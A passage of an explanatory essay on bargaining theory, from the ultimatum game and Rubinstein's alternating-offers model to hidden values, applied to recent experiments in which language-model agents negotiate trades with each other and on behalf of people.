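If the AI does learn which offers earn it the most, a modest change in people's answers can change its behaviour. Suppose 80% of people would normally accept $3 of $10. Offering $3 then earns the AI $5.60 on average, more than the $5 it would earn from an equal split that everyone accepts. If only 65% accept $3 because they know they are training the AI, that offer earns $4.55 on average, and the AI learns to offer $5, even to people who would have taken $3.

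This makes refusing during training more credible than an ordinary threat, because the person has something to gain by carrying it out. The benefit could disappear if developers later retrained the AI on people who didn't know about the training and accepted $3 as usual. It would also be less secure if the same people became more lenient after training the AI. Treiman and colleagues invited participants back for a second session but left its results out of the paper, so these experiments don't show how long the stricter behaviour lasts.

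## When rejection leads to a counter-offer

Refusing a poor offer can also bring a better one within the same negotiation if the responder can make a counter-offer. The ultimatum game doesn't allow counter-offers, but most haggling does. When they are allowed, a player who cares only about money can have good reason to turn down 40% of the total. How much she can demand depends on how much each side loses by waiting.

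### Two rounds

Suppose the proposer offers the responder part of $10. If she refuses, the total shrinks to a fraction *d* of what it was, so $9 is left if *d* is 0.9. She then makes an offer that the proposer can only accept or refuse.

The second round is an ultimatum game with the roles reversed, so in theory she offers him nothing and keeps $9. She therefore rejects any first-round offer below $9. He offers her $9 and keeps $1, the amount that would be lost if she refused. In general, his first offer has to be the fraction *d* of the total. If *d* is 0.25, he offers $2.50 and keeps $7.50.

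A third round would give the last offer back to him. The table shows what he keeps if *d* is 0.9 and both players care only about money.

| Rounds allowed | Who makes the last offer | First proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer | $10.00 |
| 2 | Responder | $1.00 |
| 3 | Proposer | $9.10 |
| 4 | Responder | $1.81 |
| 10 | Responder | $3.43 |
| 11 | Proposer | $6.91 |
| 50 | Responder | $5.24 |
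| No limit | Nobody | $5.26 |

The right to make the last offer is worth almost all of the money in a short game but very little in a long one, because in a long game most of the money would be gone before anyone made the last offer.

### No last round

Ariel Rubinstein solved the game with no last round in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). The players take turns making offers until one of them accepts. The money no longer shrinks, but each player values it less the later it comes. A dollar in the next round is worth *d*₁ dollars now to the proposer and *d*₂ dollars now to the responder, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their discount factors. With a factor of 0.9, $10 in the next round is worth $9 now.

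Backward induction has no last round to start from, but the game looks the same each time a given player is about to make an offer. Let *x* be the share the proposer keeps when it is his turn and *y* the share the responder keeps when it is hers. He offers the least she will accept, which is what *y* would be worth to her after a round's wait, so 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*. In the same way, 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*. Combining the two equations gives

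*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If both players' discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 53%. If the responder's is 0.8 instead, the first proposer gets 0.2/0.28, or 71%. The responder accepts the first offer in either case, so neither player loses anything to delay.

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. There is a short proof for the case where both players have the same factor *d*. Let *M* and *m* be the largest and smallest shares that any subgame-perfect equilibrium gives to the player about to make an offer. If the other player rejects the offer, she makes the next one and gets at least *m* a round later, which is worth *dm* now, so *M* is at most 1 − *dm*. She can't get more than *M* by rejecting, so she accepts anything above *dM*, and *m* is at least 1 − *dM*. Subtracting the second bound from the first shows that *M* − *m*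 is at most *d*(*M* − *m*). Since *d* is below 1, *M* and *m* must be equal.

### What patience does

A responder who refuses an offer in the ultimatum game gets nothing, but in Rubinstein's game she can make a counter-offer in the next round. If both players' discount factors are 0.9, she can get 53% by waiting a round, which is worth 47% to her now. Her threat to refuse 40% is therefore credible even if she doesn't care about fairness.

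Bargaining power now comes from the ability to wait, rather than from the right to make the only offer. If the responder can't wait at all, *d*₂ is 0 and the proposer keeps everything, as in the ultimatum game. If the proposer can't wait at all, he keeps 1 − *d*₂, as in the two-round game.

Outside options also work differently in the two games. A responder who could get 40% elsewhere would get 40% in the ultimatum game. In Rubinstein's game with discount factors of 0.9, the same option changes nothing, because she already gets 47% and has no reason to leave. An outside option helps her there only if it is worth more than 47%.

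The result depends on what form the cost of delay takes. Suppose the players divide $10, and each round of delay costs the proposer 10 cents and the responder 11 cents, however much they end up with. The proposer then gets all $10. If the costs are swapped, the proposer gets only 10 cents. It's hard to believe that a one-cent difference would decide a real negotiation. People in laboratory experiments also depart considerably from the theory, and their behaviour depends on the number of rounds, their experience and what they think is fair.

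### Shorter delays

Moving first matters less as counter-offers come faster. Suppose that both players' money loses 10% of its value over a year. The first proposer gets 52.6% if each counter-offer takes a year and 50.2% if it takes a month. If the responder's money loses 20% a year instead, the first proposer's share falls from 71.4% with yearly counter-offers to 68.2% with monthly ones. As the delay shrinks further, the share approaches 67.9%, which is still above half because the first proposer is more patient.

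If the players are equally patient, the result approaches the Nash solution. In the earlier $100 example, the proposer's utility was the number of dollars he kept and the responder's was the square root of the number she received. If a round's delay multiplies both utilities by *d*, his offer is

100*d*² / (1 + *d* + *d*²).

He offers $29.89 if *d* is 0.9 and $33.00 if it is 0.99. The Nash solution gives her $33.33.

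Compared with his proposal, hers multiplies his utility by *d* and divides her own by *d*, so both proposals have the same product of utilities. As *d* approaches 1, the two proposals converge from either side on the point where that product is largest, which is the Nash solution.

### Hidden values

In Rubinstein's model, each player knows what a deal is worth to the other. Suppose instead that the seller of the used car, which is worth $5,000 to him, knows only that it is worth between $5,000 and $8,000 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If he can name just one price, he earns the most on average by asking $6,500. Half of all buyers refuse, including one who would have paid $6,000. They refuse because the price is more than the car is worth to them, not because they are angry, irrational or concerned about fairness.

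Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. When each side knows only its own value and can't be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee a trade whenever both would benefit. More rounds help, because a seller whose price is refused can lower it. But a buyer who expects this may refuse a price he would otherwise accept. Matthew Backus and colleagues found that only about a third of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay ended in immediate agreement. More patient buyers paid less, as Rubinstein's theory would suggest.

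*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led study, reports on 15,000 simulated negotiations between language models. Five models each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. Only the seller knew the lowest price it could accept, and only the buyer knew the highest it could pay. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they took turns for up to ten rounds. Either could send messages or walk away.

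In 400 of the listings, some price would have benefited both sides. For these listings, the table shows each model's average share of the gain, first over completed deals only and then with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Model | Share as buyer | With failures | Share as seller | With failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
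| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

The ultimatum game would be a poor guide to these results. Sellers, who named the first price, usually got more than half of the gain but seldom nearly all of it. Their advantage varied with the model. The seller got 51.5% of the gain when two copies of DeepSeek-V3 negotiated, and 67.7% when two copies of o3 did.

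As seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller, so it still closed nearly 96% of possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as buyer and ended its negotiations soonest, yet it got the smallest share and made the fewest deals.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute some of the difference to patience, by which they mean the number of rounds a model keeps talking. Payoffs didn't shrink with time, so a buyer that conceded early wasn't avoiding any loss from delay, and the results don't test Rubinstein's formula. All five models were instructed to open aggressively and concede gradually, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each followed those instructions. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain differently.

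A negotiator may open with a high demand whether or not their position is strong. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with people, including in six situations where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models tended to open at the extreme of what the other side might accept, regardless of how much leverage they had.

### Final offers and walk-away points

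A negotiation with a deadline becomes an ultimatum game if it reaches the last offer. The player who receives that offer should refuse anything worse than her outside option, which negotiators call a walk-away point.

Language models don't always do this. In the other 200 listings used by Bergemann's team, no price could benefit both sides, so the right result was no deal. Sellers rarely accepted a loss overall, but GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of these negotiations when o3 was the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Their instructions told them to calculate their gain before answering and never to accept a loss. Writing a minimum into a model's instructions therefore doesn't make its threat to refuse fully credible, and a buyer who keeps pushing may get a price below that minimum.

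Other agents do walk away. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues, reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other over 180,000 times. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one agent designed to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. It struggled to gain much because its counterparts often left without a deal.

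But toughness sometimes worked. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, and warm agents did better on all the main measures. One successful agent had instructions to build rapport like a therapist and use what it learned to get as much as it could. The o3 sellers also combined a hard opening with a willingness to give ground, which may be why their counterparts stayed. The agents differed in many ways, so these comparisons don't show how much warmth itself contributed.

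### A market with competing buyers

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trading experiment with competing buyers at the company, which develops the Claude AI models. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents trade belongings on their behalf. Each agent had $100 to spend and learned its employee's wishes in a short interview. The agents didn't consult the employees once trading began.

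The experimenters ran four parallel markets. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. These estimates cover only completed sales, so Opus may also have been better at finding promising deals. In one case, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same stone and let a buyer talk the price down to $35. The ultimatum game leaves out the search for buyers and the bidding among them.

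The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a modest preference.

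A habit of rejecting unfair offers is of little use to people who can't tell when an offer is unfair. Someone whose Haiku agent sold a broken bicycle for $38 had no reason to object, because they couldn't tell from the deal that Opus could get $65 from the same buyer.

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but Anthropic found no significant effect on sales or on the prices buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had asked for higher prices in the interview. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled experiment in which agents traded books, also found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did. The agents in that experiment also didn't know their owners' preferences well. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked pairs of books the way its owner did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

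### Talk and trades over several goods

Talk can help two sides find a better deal, but it can also weaken one side's bargaining position. In one of the all-Opus markets, a buyer's agent looking for a bicycle announced that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. A seller's agent that made full use of the announcement might have held out for more.

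*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested whether agents could find a better deal by talking. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. In the basic version, the first agent valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, while the second valued A at 1 and B at 2. Splitting both goods equally gives each agent 150. If each takes all of the good it values more, both get 200. All four bargaining solutions compared earlier give this second division, so the agents did not have to choose between fairness and efficiency.

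When two Llama models negotiated freely, they agreed in at least 90% of trials, but their deals captured only about 75% to 76% of the possible value. An equal split of both goods would capture 75%. The models may have settled for equal shares because these sounded fair, although we can't tell from an average whether they did so every time. In one trial, an agent took 60 units of A and 40 of B, which would capture 80% with the values above.

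Requiring offers in a fixed format raised agreement to 100%. It raised the value captured from 76% to 83–84% for the larger model, but hardly changed it for the smaller one. A fixed format also makes it clear when there is a deal. In free conversation, one agent made a counter-offer and accepted it in the same message, and the researchers' software missed two real agreements because of how the agents worded them. Bergemann's team avoided this problem by keeping binding offers separate from messages.

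This is weak evidence about AI agents in general. Albayaydh and Zhao used two fairly small models from one family and ran only 30 trials per condition, always with the same model on both sides. They base their efficiency standard on Rubinstein's theory, but delay didn't reduce their agents' payoffs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a more patient agent gets a larger share.
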